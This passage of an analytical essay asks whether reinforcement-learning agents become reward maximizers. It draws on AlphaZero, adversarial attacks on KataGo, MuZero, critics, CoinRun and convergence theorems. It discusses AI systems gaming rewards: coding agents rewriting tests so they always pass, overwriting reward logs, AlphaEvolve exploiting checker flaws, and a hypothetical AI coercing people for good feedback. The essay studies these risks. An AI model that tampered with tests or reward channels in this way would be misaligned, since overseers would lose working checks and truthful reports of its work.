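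These numbers don't show that search is the main contributor, though. Before AlphaGo, Go programs searched with random playouts instead of a learned evaluation, and they stalled below professional strength. The bare network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that beat the European champion in 2015. Alone, neither component comes close to 5,185. Most of the strength comes from combining them, so it is hard to say what "most of the optimization" would mean for a system like this.

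After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. So Turner's example of a program that pursues captures did exist for a while. More training removed the habit, as Branwen would expect, because a player that captures greedily loses to one that doesn't.

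### Beating KataGo

A learned evaluation can remain badly wrong, as it did in KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group.

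| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two percentages are uncertain by ten points or more because they come from 50 games each. KataGo is far better than any human at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value estimate gives it a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

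A participant in the argument between Branwen and Turner cited these attacks as evidence that value estimates aren't accurate enough even in Go, which should be the best case for a planner. Branwen replied that systems without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. The table supports this, since the adversary does best against KataGo without search. But adding search improves KataGo's results very slowly. It still loses most of its games against the adversary at 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 visits.

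More training helped against this adversary. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The adversary's win rate then fell steadily, and against one later network it won none of 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a variation of the trick to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

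KataGo loses these games because it misjudges who is winning, not because it values ring-shaped groups. A person who badly wants to win can make the same kind of mistake, so the attacks are poor evidence for Turner's claim that such a system may optimize something other than winning. But they do count against predicting a searching program's behavior by assuming that it gets the most reward available. The program chooses the action with the highest *predicted* reward, and that prediction may still be wrong after ten million simulations.

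### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero has a perfect simulator, because its programmers gave it the rules. Most real tasks don't come with one. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, has to learn its own. One function turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the move probabilities and the value from a hidden state:

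$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}^k,v^k)=f(s^k).$$

The trainer checks these predictions against what happened over the next five steps. The hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and the search's moves, so it doesn't need to look like the board or the screen. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go without knowing the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

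This weakens Branwen's argument from unlimited search. More search with a learned model brings the program closer to the best plan *according to the model*, because even a complete tree ends in the model's predictions rather than the true results it would reach with the true rules. In Go this hardly affected performance, since MuZero gained as much from extra search time as a program with a perfect simulator. In the Atari games, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

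In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied where search helps MuZero. They turned off the full search for different uses within MuZero and tested it on eight tasks, including two Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board.

| Full search used for | Median score (full MuZero = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of lookahead when computing training targets) | 46.7% |
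| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

The trained network kept about 90% of its performance when it acted without search. Search depth also mattered surprisingly little, and networks trained with trees only two steps deep did reasonably well even at Go. Search during the final test was crucial mainly for Go and for Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

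On most of these tasks, then, search on predicted reward serves mainly to train the network. Branwen could say that the network has cached the results of the search, and Turner that the finished network acts without using reward at all. Both would be right, so whether the network counts as a reward maximizer depends on the definition. A network that acts without search is not an explicit reward maximizer simply because a reward-maximizing search trained it, though it may behave almost identically to one on familiar tasks.

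The search becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with the true rewards in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The errors grew with the number of steps predicted, and were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero seldom took. Without the network's move probabilities to guide it, the search worked to some extent in one task and failed completely in the other two, because the move probabilities had kept it in areas where the model was accurate.

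Hamrick and colleagues found a related problem that a better model didn't fix. They gave MuZero a perfect simulator but replaced its usual search with one that tried every action in turn. Performance collapsed, apparently because the value estimates were worst for actions that the policy rarely took. This is the same kind of error as the mistaken 0.6 for move A, but a search that tries every action can't avoid it.

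These findings also matter for reward tampering. A well-behaved agent has never tried to interfere with its reward signal, so its learned model may not accurately predict what would happen if it did. Such a planner seems more likely to discover tampering by accident than by foresight. But an inaccurate model can also overestimate the reward a plan would bring, and the planner searches for the plan with the highest estimate.

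### A simulator without a reward channel

AlphaZero fits the definition of an explicit reward maximizer fairly well. It has a component that predicts its reward, and it uses those predictions to choose moves. Still, it doesn't need to be stopped from tampering with the computer that keeps its score.

AlphaZero can't represent a plan to change how its games are scored, because its simulator contains only the game. For chess, the network's input consists of the positions of the pieces over the last eight turns, whose move it is, and bookkeeping such as castling rights and repeated positions. AlphaZero's possible actions are chess moves, and the simulator applies the rules to a move and returns a new position. The simulator doesn't contain a computer, a register holding the result, or engineers who might intervene. Every plan AlphaZero can consider is a sequence of legal moves, so more search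 won't help it find a way to change the scoring. Cohen made a similar concession about agents that have only ever seen chess boards.

Tree search therefore makes an agent maximize reward, but it does not by itself let the agent consider tampering with that reward. Whether the agent can consider tampering depends on whether its model of the world includes the process that produces the reward, and whether its actions can affect that process.

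MuZero is slightly more vulnerable than AlphaZero to errors in recorded reward, because it learns rewards from what the environment records. If it triggered a bug that added a million points, its search could begin to favor moves that trigger the bug again, just as a planner that accidentally overwrote its reward register could learn to seek out the register. AlphaZero can't be misled in this way because its programmers wrote the scoring of finished games into the search.

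### Search in frontier systems

The simplest search used with language models is best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The language model that generated the answers may never have represented reward.

Selection also magnifies rare flaws. Suppose 1% of a model's answers exploit a weakness in the reward model and always get the highest score. If the user sees the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the chance that it is one of these is $1-0.99^n$, which is 1% for a single answer, 15% for 16 answers and 92% for 256. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect at OpenAI in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones to select answers. As they selected from more answers, the large model's score rose at first and then sometimes fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

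Best-of-$n$ is much weaker than AlphaZero's search because it can only choose among complete answers that the model can already produce. But developers can also train the model on the selected answers, just as AlphaZero's training moves its network toward the output of its search. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something like this with its reasoning model R1, sampling several answers to each problem and keeping the correct ones as training examples.

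DeepSeek also tried real tree search, and its 2025 report on R1 lists the attempt among its failures. The researchers had the model break its answers into steps and searched over them, guided by a value model. Because text allows far more continuations than chess, they limited the number of branches at each step, but the search then got stuck on mediocre answers. They also had difficulty training a value model to judge half-finished arguments. The researchers concluded that search could improve answers when a good value model was already available, but that repeatedly improving the model through its own searches remained a challenge. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1's reinforcement learning instead.

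Search has worked better where software can check the result. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program verifies every step. It searches a tree of possible proof steps with a network trained in the style of AlphaZero, and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Like a chess simulator, Lean computes the exact result of each action but does not model the machinery that records the reward. A theorem badly translated into Lean could still have an easy proof that does not establish the original theorem, and exploiting this would be specification gaming.

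AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The search uses actual scores rather than learned predictions of them, so it meets Turner's condition of explicit search on a reward criterion better than AlphaZero does. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited flaws in the checking code, such as gaps left by a numerical approximation. Gemini itself doesn't need to have a high score as its goal for this to happen, because the selection takes place outside the model.

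It is unclear whether search plays a large part in the strongest general models of 2026. Google describes Gemini's Deep Think mode as exploring many ideas in parallel before settling on an answer. A learned reward model might select that answer, or the language model itself might.

Tree search would make the most difference for coding agents. A developer can save the state of a container (an isolated working copy of a computer system), let the agent try a command, and restore the container to try another. This gives the reversible access that Moerland and colleagues require of a model, without a learned or handwritten simulator. A search could explore many sequences of commands and score each one by running the tests.

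Unlike a chess simulator, the container may include the reward channel, since the test files and the timer can be on the same disk as the code. If one branch of the search rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it scores as well as a branch that fixes the program, and on a hard problem it may be the only branch that scores. The search would then choose it regardless of why the language model proposed the commands, and training on the search's choices would make such commands more likely. Developers can prevent this tampering by copying only the finished code out of the container and testing it on another machine, though hard-coded answers would still pass poor tests.

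## Does a learned value estimate make reward the goal?

AlphaZero's search relies on a value estimate, but a system can learn one without searching. Actor-critic training uses two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. Since the critic is trained only to predict reward, it seems a likely place for a model-free system to acquire reward as a goal.

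### How the critic trains the actor

After each action, the trainer compares the critic's estimate for the old state with the reward received plus the estimate for the new state:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

This difference, called the temporal-difference (TD) error, is positive when things are going better than the critic predicted. The trainer moves $V(s)$ by a fraction of $\delta$ to bring the next prediction closer, and changes the actor's parameters by $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. This is the usual policy gradient update with the TD error as the multiplier.

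Suppose a coding agent is looking for a bug and the critic estimates an even chance that it will pass the tests, so $V(s)=0.5$. When the agent opens a file and finds a suspicious line, the estimate rises to $V(s')=0.8$. No tests have run yet, so $r=0$, and with $\gamma=1$ the TD error is $0+0.8-0.5=0.3$. The trainer reinforces opening the file by 0.3 although no reward has arrived.

The critic may be wrong. If the estimate again climbs to 0.9 but the tests then fail, the reward is 0 and the three TD errors are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.9. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, describe the standard compromise, generalized advantage estimation, which weights the error $l$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ and sums the results. With $\lambda=0$, the multiplier for opening the file stays at 0.3. With $\lambda=0.5$ it is about 0.13, and with $\lambda=0.9$ it is −0.34. With $\lambda=1$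 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual result minus the first estimate, or −0.5.

At $\lambda=1$, the critic is therefore only a baseline, and its mistakes add noise without changing the average update. At lower values of $\lambda$, its mistakes do change the average update, so the actor can learn to reach states that the critic overrates, at least until the critic is trained on how those states turn out.

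None of this requires the actor to represent reward. A critic may even make the actor less likely to do so, because it credits particular pieces of progress, such as finding the right line, whereas a single score at the end reinforces everything in the episode alike.

### Training with a value estimate and acting on one

PPO uses the critic only during training. Developers then discard it and release the actor, so training with a critic doesn't make the released model an explicit reward maximizer.

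Value-based agents learn the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of each action, keep these estimates, and take the action with the highest one, as DeepMind's early Atari programs did. Such an agent chooses actions for their predicted effect on reward, so in familiar situations it fits the definition of an explicit reward maximizer. Herd's argument also requires the agent's estimates to be accurate, which is a harder condition to meet.

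A learned value estimate is a number, with no record of where the reward came from. If engineers switched the reward off, the agent would keep taking the same actions until enough zero rewards had lowered its estimates. In unfamiliar situations, including its first chance to tamper with its reward, the agent pursues whatever features the network learned to associate with reward.

### The coin and the wall

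The agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin had both an actor and a critic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent saw only the screen pixels and earned 10 points for collecting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

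The researchers examined the critic separately, using 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic assigned high value to the place where the agent used to receive reward.

To test whether the actor shared the critic's goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an actor with the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the actor carried on.

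The two networks had therefore learned different things from the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to generalize one way rather than another. The networks' different tasks may be enough to explain it. Moving right is a good action almost everywhere in the level, but the critic's prediction of discounted reward depends on how near the end is, and the wall is a good sign of that.

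This is evidence against assuming that a network trained to predict reward ends up valuing reward. An agent that used this critic to choose its actions would have gone to the wall instead of the coin. The result also shows that fixing the critic would not be enough in PPO, because the actor can generalize differently from the critic.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever the coins were placed. More training on the original levels would have done little, because the wall predicted the reward perfectly there and left no TD error to correct.

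### Byrnes on sculpting desires

Steven Byrnes thinks future AI may resemble the brain, which he describes as acting on its value estimates and continually updating them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works and searches for good plans. The other adjusts desires to match reward, by TD learning or something similar. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's picture of the world but not their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire to do it again. The person then uses their desires to judge imagined plans, including plans for things they have never done.

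The longer the second algorithm runs, the better the desires predict reward, including reward obtained through loopholes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system may come to favour kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. Stopping the updates causes the opposite problem, under-sculpting, in which the system keeps desires for things that merely accompanied reward up to that point. Byrnes identifies over-sculpting with specification gaming, of which wireheading is a special case, and under-sculpting with goal misgeneralization.

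A critic with two weights shows both problems. It values a plan by adding one weight if the code will work and another if the tests will pass. Both weights start at zero, and the reward is 1 whenever the tests pass. While the code works exactly when the tests pass, every update raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5. The agent then realizes that it could edit the tests.

| | Weight on working code | Weight on passing tests | Value of a certain fix | Value of a fix with a 40% chance | Value of editing the tests |
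|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it has ever edited the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After many updates on edited tests and honest fixes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the top row, the agent prefers an honest fix when it is sure of one, but edits the tests when the problem is hard. Editing the tests earns a reward of 1 where the critic predicted 0.5, and the updates shift the weight from working code to passing tests. If the agent later discovered that it could write a 1 directly to the log, the same process would shift the weight toward the log. Freezing the critic in the top row prevents this, but the agent still cheats on hard problems.

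CoinRun suggests a limit to Byrnes's argument. Updating pulls an agent's desires toward reward itself only if the agent meets situations where reward occurs without its usual correlates, or the correlates occur without reward. Convergence proofs also have to assume that the agent meets such situations. A fixed set of training levels may never include them, but an agent that keeps learning while it works in the open world will probably meet some, and one that plans can seek them out.

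Byrnes also argues that stopping training early won't work. Statisticians do this because a model tends to learn the true pattern before the noise, but Byrnes doubts that a system first learns the desires people want it to have. "Don't get caught being misleading" is probably easier to learn than "don't be misleading", because being caught leads directly to other people's annoyance. If so, even the first updates push the system toward the wrong desire.

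Byrnes finds more promise in blocking only some updates. People do this when they avoid cigarettes so they don't become addicted, much as Turner's robot leaves its button alone. Byrnes thinks human compassion has something similar built in, because people learn what others feel when those others are present and don't unlearn it when the others are out of sight. But concepts like "human flourishing" are fuzzy, and an AI with frozen desires may extend them to new situations in ways nobody wanted. Byrnes offers no solution to the dilemma. One commenter replied that people lived alongside slaves for most of history without much compassion, and that a lot of morality comes from culture, which an AI can also learn.

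This argument concerns a kind of system that nobody has built yet, and it is only as strong as its analogy with the brain. Today's language models don't obviously have a separate store of desires that an engineer could freeze.

### Do frontier models have critics?

GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, has no critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the trainer gives every token in answer $i$ the multiplier

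$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the tokens of the passing answers get 1.73 and those of the failing ones −0.58. If all eight pass, nothing changes. As *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes, the group's mean stands in for the value of the prompt. It is a value estimate of a sort, but the trainer computes it afresh from actual scores, and no network learns it.

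The main reason for leaving the critic out is the memory it needs. A critic is typically about as large as the language model, according to *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and both have to be in memory at the same time.

Researchers are returning to critics for long tasks, where a single final score reveals little about which of several hundred steps mattered. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops group comparisons because they fit badly with training that updates the policy while attempts are still under way. *Li²SAO* (2026) starts with group comparisons and switches to the critic once its predictions are good enough. The critic helped assign credit across long sequences of tool use but helped little when the model answered in one turn.

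Qi and colleagues found that training with a critic matched or beat a group method on mathematics, using one answer per prompt instead of 16. Their experiments also show that a critic's estimates can differ greatly from actual rewards. In one test, every reward was 0 or 1, but an ordinary critic predicted values outside that range, and training became unstable. Training a critic partly on its own earlier predictions made it fit those predictions almost perfectly, but that fit did not measure how well it predicted actual scores.

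Such errors matter because the actor learns from them. With $\lambda=0.99$, the actual score has a weight of 37% in the update of a token 100 steps from the end, but only about 0.004% at 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues prefer to adjust $\lambda$ to the length of the answer. At their best setting, the score has a weight of about 8% for the earliest tokens, and the critic's predictions along the way make up the other 92%. The researchers correct the critic itself against actual scores, which keeps it tied to reward on the kinds of answers the model writes in training.

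They also tried giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy never receives, and the critic learned faster. In this arrangement, the critic has more information about the grader than the policy does, but developers discard the critic after training.

In other designs, the actor and critic can share parameters. *SAPO* (2026) puts the policy, the state values and the action values into one model. Updates that improve the value predictions also change the network that chooses the tokens, so training directly encourages that network to represent expected reward. The network still might not use that representation to choose tokens. But if a developer used the value output to pick among candidate steps after release, the system as a whole would act on a value estimate.

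Whether the strongest closed models trained with a critic isn't public, but the published methods all train a policy that can run without one.

### Value signals inside language models

A policy could also learn to predict reward without being given a critic. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt and found internal features that closely matched TD errors. Changing those features disrupted the model's value calculations. Llama had learned this from predicting text, but the rewards it tracked were those in the prompt, which had no connection with the scores used to train a language model.

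In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report something closer to a critic. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer a question correctly. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which the researchers call value neurons. They also report "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows TD errors. The activity of one such neuron rose when the model found a key step in a proof or calculation and dipped when the model made a mistake.

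When the model had read the question but not begun to answer, the value neurons predicted its success only modestly well. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, they ranked the two correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone. But when Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons making up 1% of a single layer in a model trained by reinforcement learning, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the value neurons left recall of facts about the same in the layer tested.

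Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons. Probes are also easy to overinterpret. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions in a network that most affect its later layers. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well as ordinary ones (90.4% against 93.8%) and steered the model much better, so the ordinary probes had been relying partly on information that the model barely uses.

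Even if value neurons are real, they may track correctness rather than reward, because "reward" in these experiments means a correct answer. Keeping track of whether its reasoning is going well is useful to a model whatever its goal. A better test would use problems with a faulty answer key. If the neurons predicted what the grader accepts even when the grader is wrong, they would be predicting reward and not just correctness. Showing that the model pursues reward would take a further experiment, in which changing the prediction changed whether the model gave the correct answer or the one the grader accepts.

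Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a signal for good and bad feelings affects a model's choices. They built the signal from the difference between the model's activations on passages about states such as contentment and passages about states such as dread. The model then wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and the researchers added the signal while it processed one of them. They then switched the signal off and asked the model to choose a zone. It tended to choose the one with the positive signal, even when the visible text was identical and only the stored computations differed. Five of the seven models tested showed this effect robustly.

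The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the signal seems to attach to the place, rather like the value of a state. It was nearly absent in a base model and appeared mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method that uses no critic. Preference training may therefore teach models to act on something like a value estimate. But the signal comes from descriptions of emotions, and nobody has shown that it predicts the reward a model received in training.

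Berg and Kaiser also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control the signal. A system that pursued a high internal value for its own sake should turn on the positive signal, a simple form of wireheading. The model didn't tend to do that, but it regularly removed a negative signal that the researchers had imposed. It did so more often when the signal was stronger, and more often than it removed random interference of the same size.

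## What convergence theorems promise, and how much exploration they need

The critic in CoinRun valued the wall instead of the coin because the training levels never separated the two. A learner that repeatedly met every situation and tried every action in it would eventually correct such a mistake. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim, showing that the learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Some people cite these proofs as a reason to expect reward maximizers, but their relevance to real training depends on what the learner has to try before it finds that policy.

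### The guarantees and their conditions

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After each step it moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at the right pace. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the table can reach the optimal values from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. It hardly matters otherwise how the learner picks its actions, and the table would converge even if the learner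 always acted at random.

A learner that always acts at random never benefits from what it knows. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved a similar convergence result for SARSA(0), a method that learns the value of the actions it actually takes. Their condition, called GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"), requires the learner to try every action infinitely often in each state it keeps returning to, while the probability that it chooses the action it currently estimates to be best approaches 1. A learner can meet this condition by exploring at random with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, where $c$ is less than 1. With four actions, such a learner tries any particular non-greedy action fewer than four times, on average, in its first million visits to a state.

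The proof also assumes a finite number of states, a separate table entry for each action in each state, and a way to get from every state to every other, so the learner can recover from any mistake. A learner that is greedy from the start has no guarantee, but Singh and colleagues point out that greedy learners had produced the world's best backgammon program and a leading system for scheduling space shuttle work. Reinforcement learning can work very well where the theorems don't apply, so its successes are no evidence that their conditions hold.

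For policy gradients, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the first such guarantee for the usual softmax policies, which turn a parameter for each action into a probability. When every state has its own parameters, the slope for one of them is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, $\pi(a|s)$ is how often it takes action $a$ there, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average. If the policy never reaches the state, $d(s)$ is zero and nothing changes, however large the reward there.

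Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that episodes can start in any state. Under that assumption, the policy converges to the optimum if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. They left open whether it would converge without the assumption. For a coding agent, the assumption would mean starting some episodes with the file that records the reward already open for editing.

### What the optimal policy does when it can tamper

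"Optimal" in these theorems means earning the most reward in the environment as modelled, and the environment may include the process that delivers the reward. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, wrote this down for a simple kind of tampering. In each state $s$, the feedback that the agent observes is the true feedback $\delta$ plus an offset $c_s$, which is zero unless something has interfered with the channel. An ordinary learner treats the sum as its reward. If it considers only the next step, its optimal policy is

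$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big\{\delta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,|\,s,a]\big\}.$$

If honest work earns a reward of 1 and pushing a lever adds 10 to the reward reading, the optimal policy pushes the lever. A theorem that guarantees convergence to the optimal policy therefore guarantees tampering, just as it would guarantee honest work if there were no lever.

The convergence theorems don't address an agent's motives. After policy gradient training, the table contains only probabilities, such as a 99.9% chance of pushing the lever when the agent is next to it. The theorems also can't show how a policy generalizes, because the table has a separate entry for each state and nothing learned in one state carries over to another. In a neural network, learning does carry over between states, and the network's motives would matter most in situations that training never covered.

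### Why the long run can be too long

Even when every condition holds, convergence may take an absurdly long time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to get within 0.07 of the optimum on average. $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all actions, begins episodes in every state equally often and knows every slope exactly, so bad luck and poor coverage aren't to blame.

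The problem is a chain of states in which the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in others. A good action can look bad until the policy has learned the states that follow it. By then training has made the action rare, and the factor $\pi(a|s)$ keeps its updates small. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates each main state needs is at least roughly the number needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

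This is a worst case, and a small change to the method avoids it. Natural policy gradient rescales the update so that both $d(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$ cancel, leaving only the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of states. For $\gamma=0.99$, with possible values from 0 to 100, it takes at most 20,000 updates to get within 1 point of the optimum. PPO is a practical relative of this method, so Li and colleagues' lower bound isn't a prediction about PPO.

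However, the fast guarantee assumes that the trainer knows the advantage of every action, including untried ones. In practice the trainer has to estimate advantages from what the policy did. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of $H+2$ states in which only the far end gives a reward. For a policy that takes the right one of four actions less than a quarter of the time in each state, even the exact slope is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ once the chain is long enough. At $H=600$ that is below $10^{-71}$. An estimate from sampled episodes would be zero, because none of them would reach the end. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain in a reasonable time, so the difficulty comes from relying on the policy to reach the reward by chance.

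### A button five actions away

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and picks one at random 10% of the time. Reaching a reward button takes five specific actions in a row, none of which the agent currently prefers, and the agent gets one chance per episode. It takes each of these actions with probability $0.1/4=0.025$, so it completes the sequence with probability $0.025^5$, or about once in 102 million episodes. Each extra action of this kind would make the expected wait 40 times longer.

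| How the agent comes to press the button | Chance per episode | Average wait in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Five random non-greedy actions in a row | 1 in 102 million | 102 million |
| The trainer starts 1% of episodes one action away | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The policy already tries the button occasionally | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One high-level action carries out the whole sequence | 1 in 40 | 40 |

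The theorem about infinite exploration applies equally to all four rows, because each agent eventually presses the button. In a million training episodes, the first agent has about a 1% chance of ever pressing it, while the others almost certainly will.

The last row draws on a point about the size of actions in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Tampering can look unlikely when it takes a long sequence of small movements, but a system that chooses among high-level instructions may need only one of them to cause it. *REALab* also predicts more accidental tampering when an agent has to handle the things that produce its feedback. Both points apply to a coding agent, which can overwrite a file with one command and often has to run the tests to do its job.

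### The cost of trying everything

Turner thinks the argument from convergence fails because it requires too much exploration. In his 2022 essay, he imagines that taking drugs on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. An algorithm that kept passing this value back through every state leading there would eventually send the learner across the world to get them. People aren't forced into this because they don't explore every possibility. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so Turner expects real agents not to explore that way, and he sees no reason training should lead them to discover wireheading.

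Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a result close to Turner's point about danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. (Cohen and Hutter also argued, with Osborne, that advanced planners would intervene in their reward.) An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This standard is modest, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

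The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognizable chances to bring it about with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many other abilities too.

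The proof starts with an agent that gives up on some plan after $n$ attempts. Everything it has seen is consistent with a world in which attempt $n+1$ brings maximal reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, so it has to keep trying every plan. If one of those plans carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

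AIXI avoids this fate because it considers what it could lose by exploring, and so it isn't asymptotically optimal. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown date, after which it gives 1 forever. The agent starts with a 50% credence that the date will never come. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent tries it. But if the second action gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The expected value of another attempt is then less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

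The event in the theorem could also be the agent taking control of its reward. If that control brought near-maximal reward forever, the No Heaven assumption would be false, but Cohen and colleagues say the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even then. An agent with a guarantee this general would try tampering for as long as it could, and would probably not last long in a dangerous world. Turner is right that agents people want to keep running won't meet this condition.

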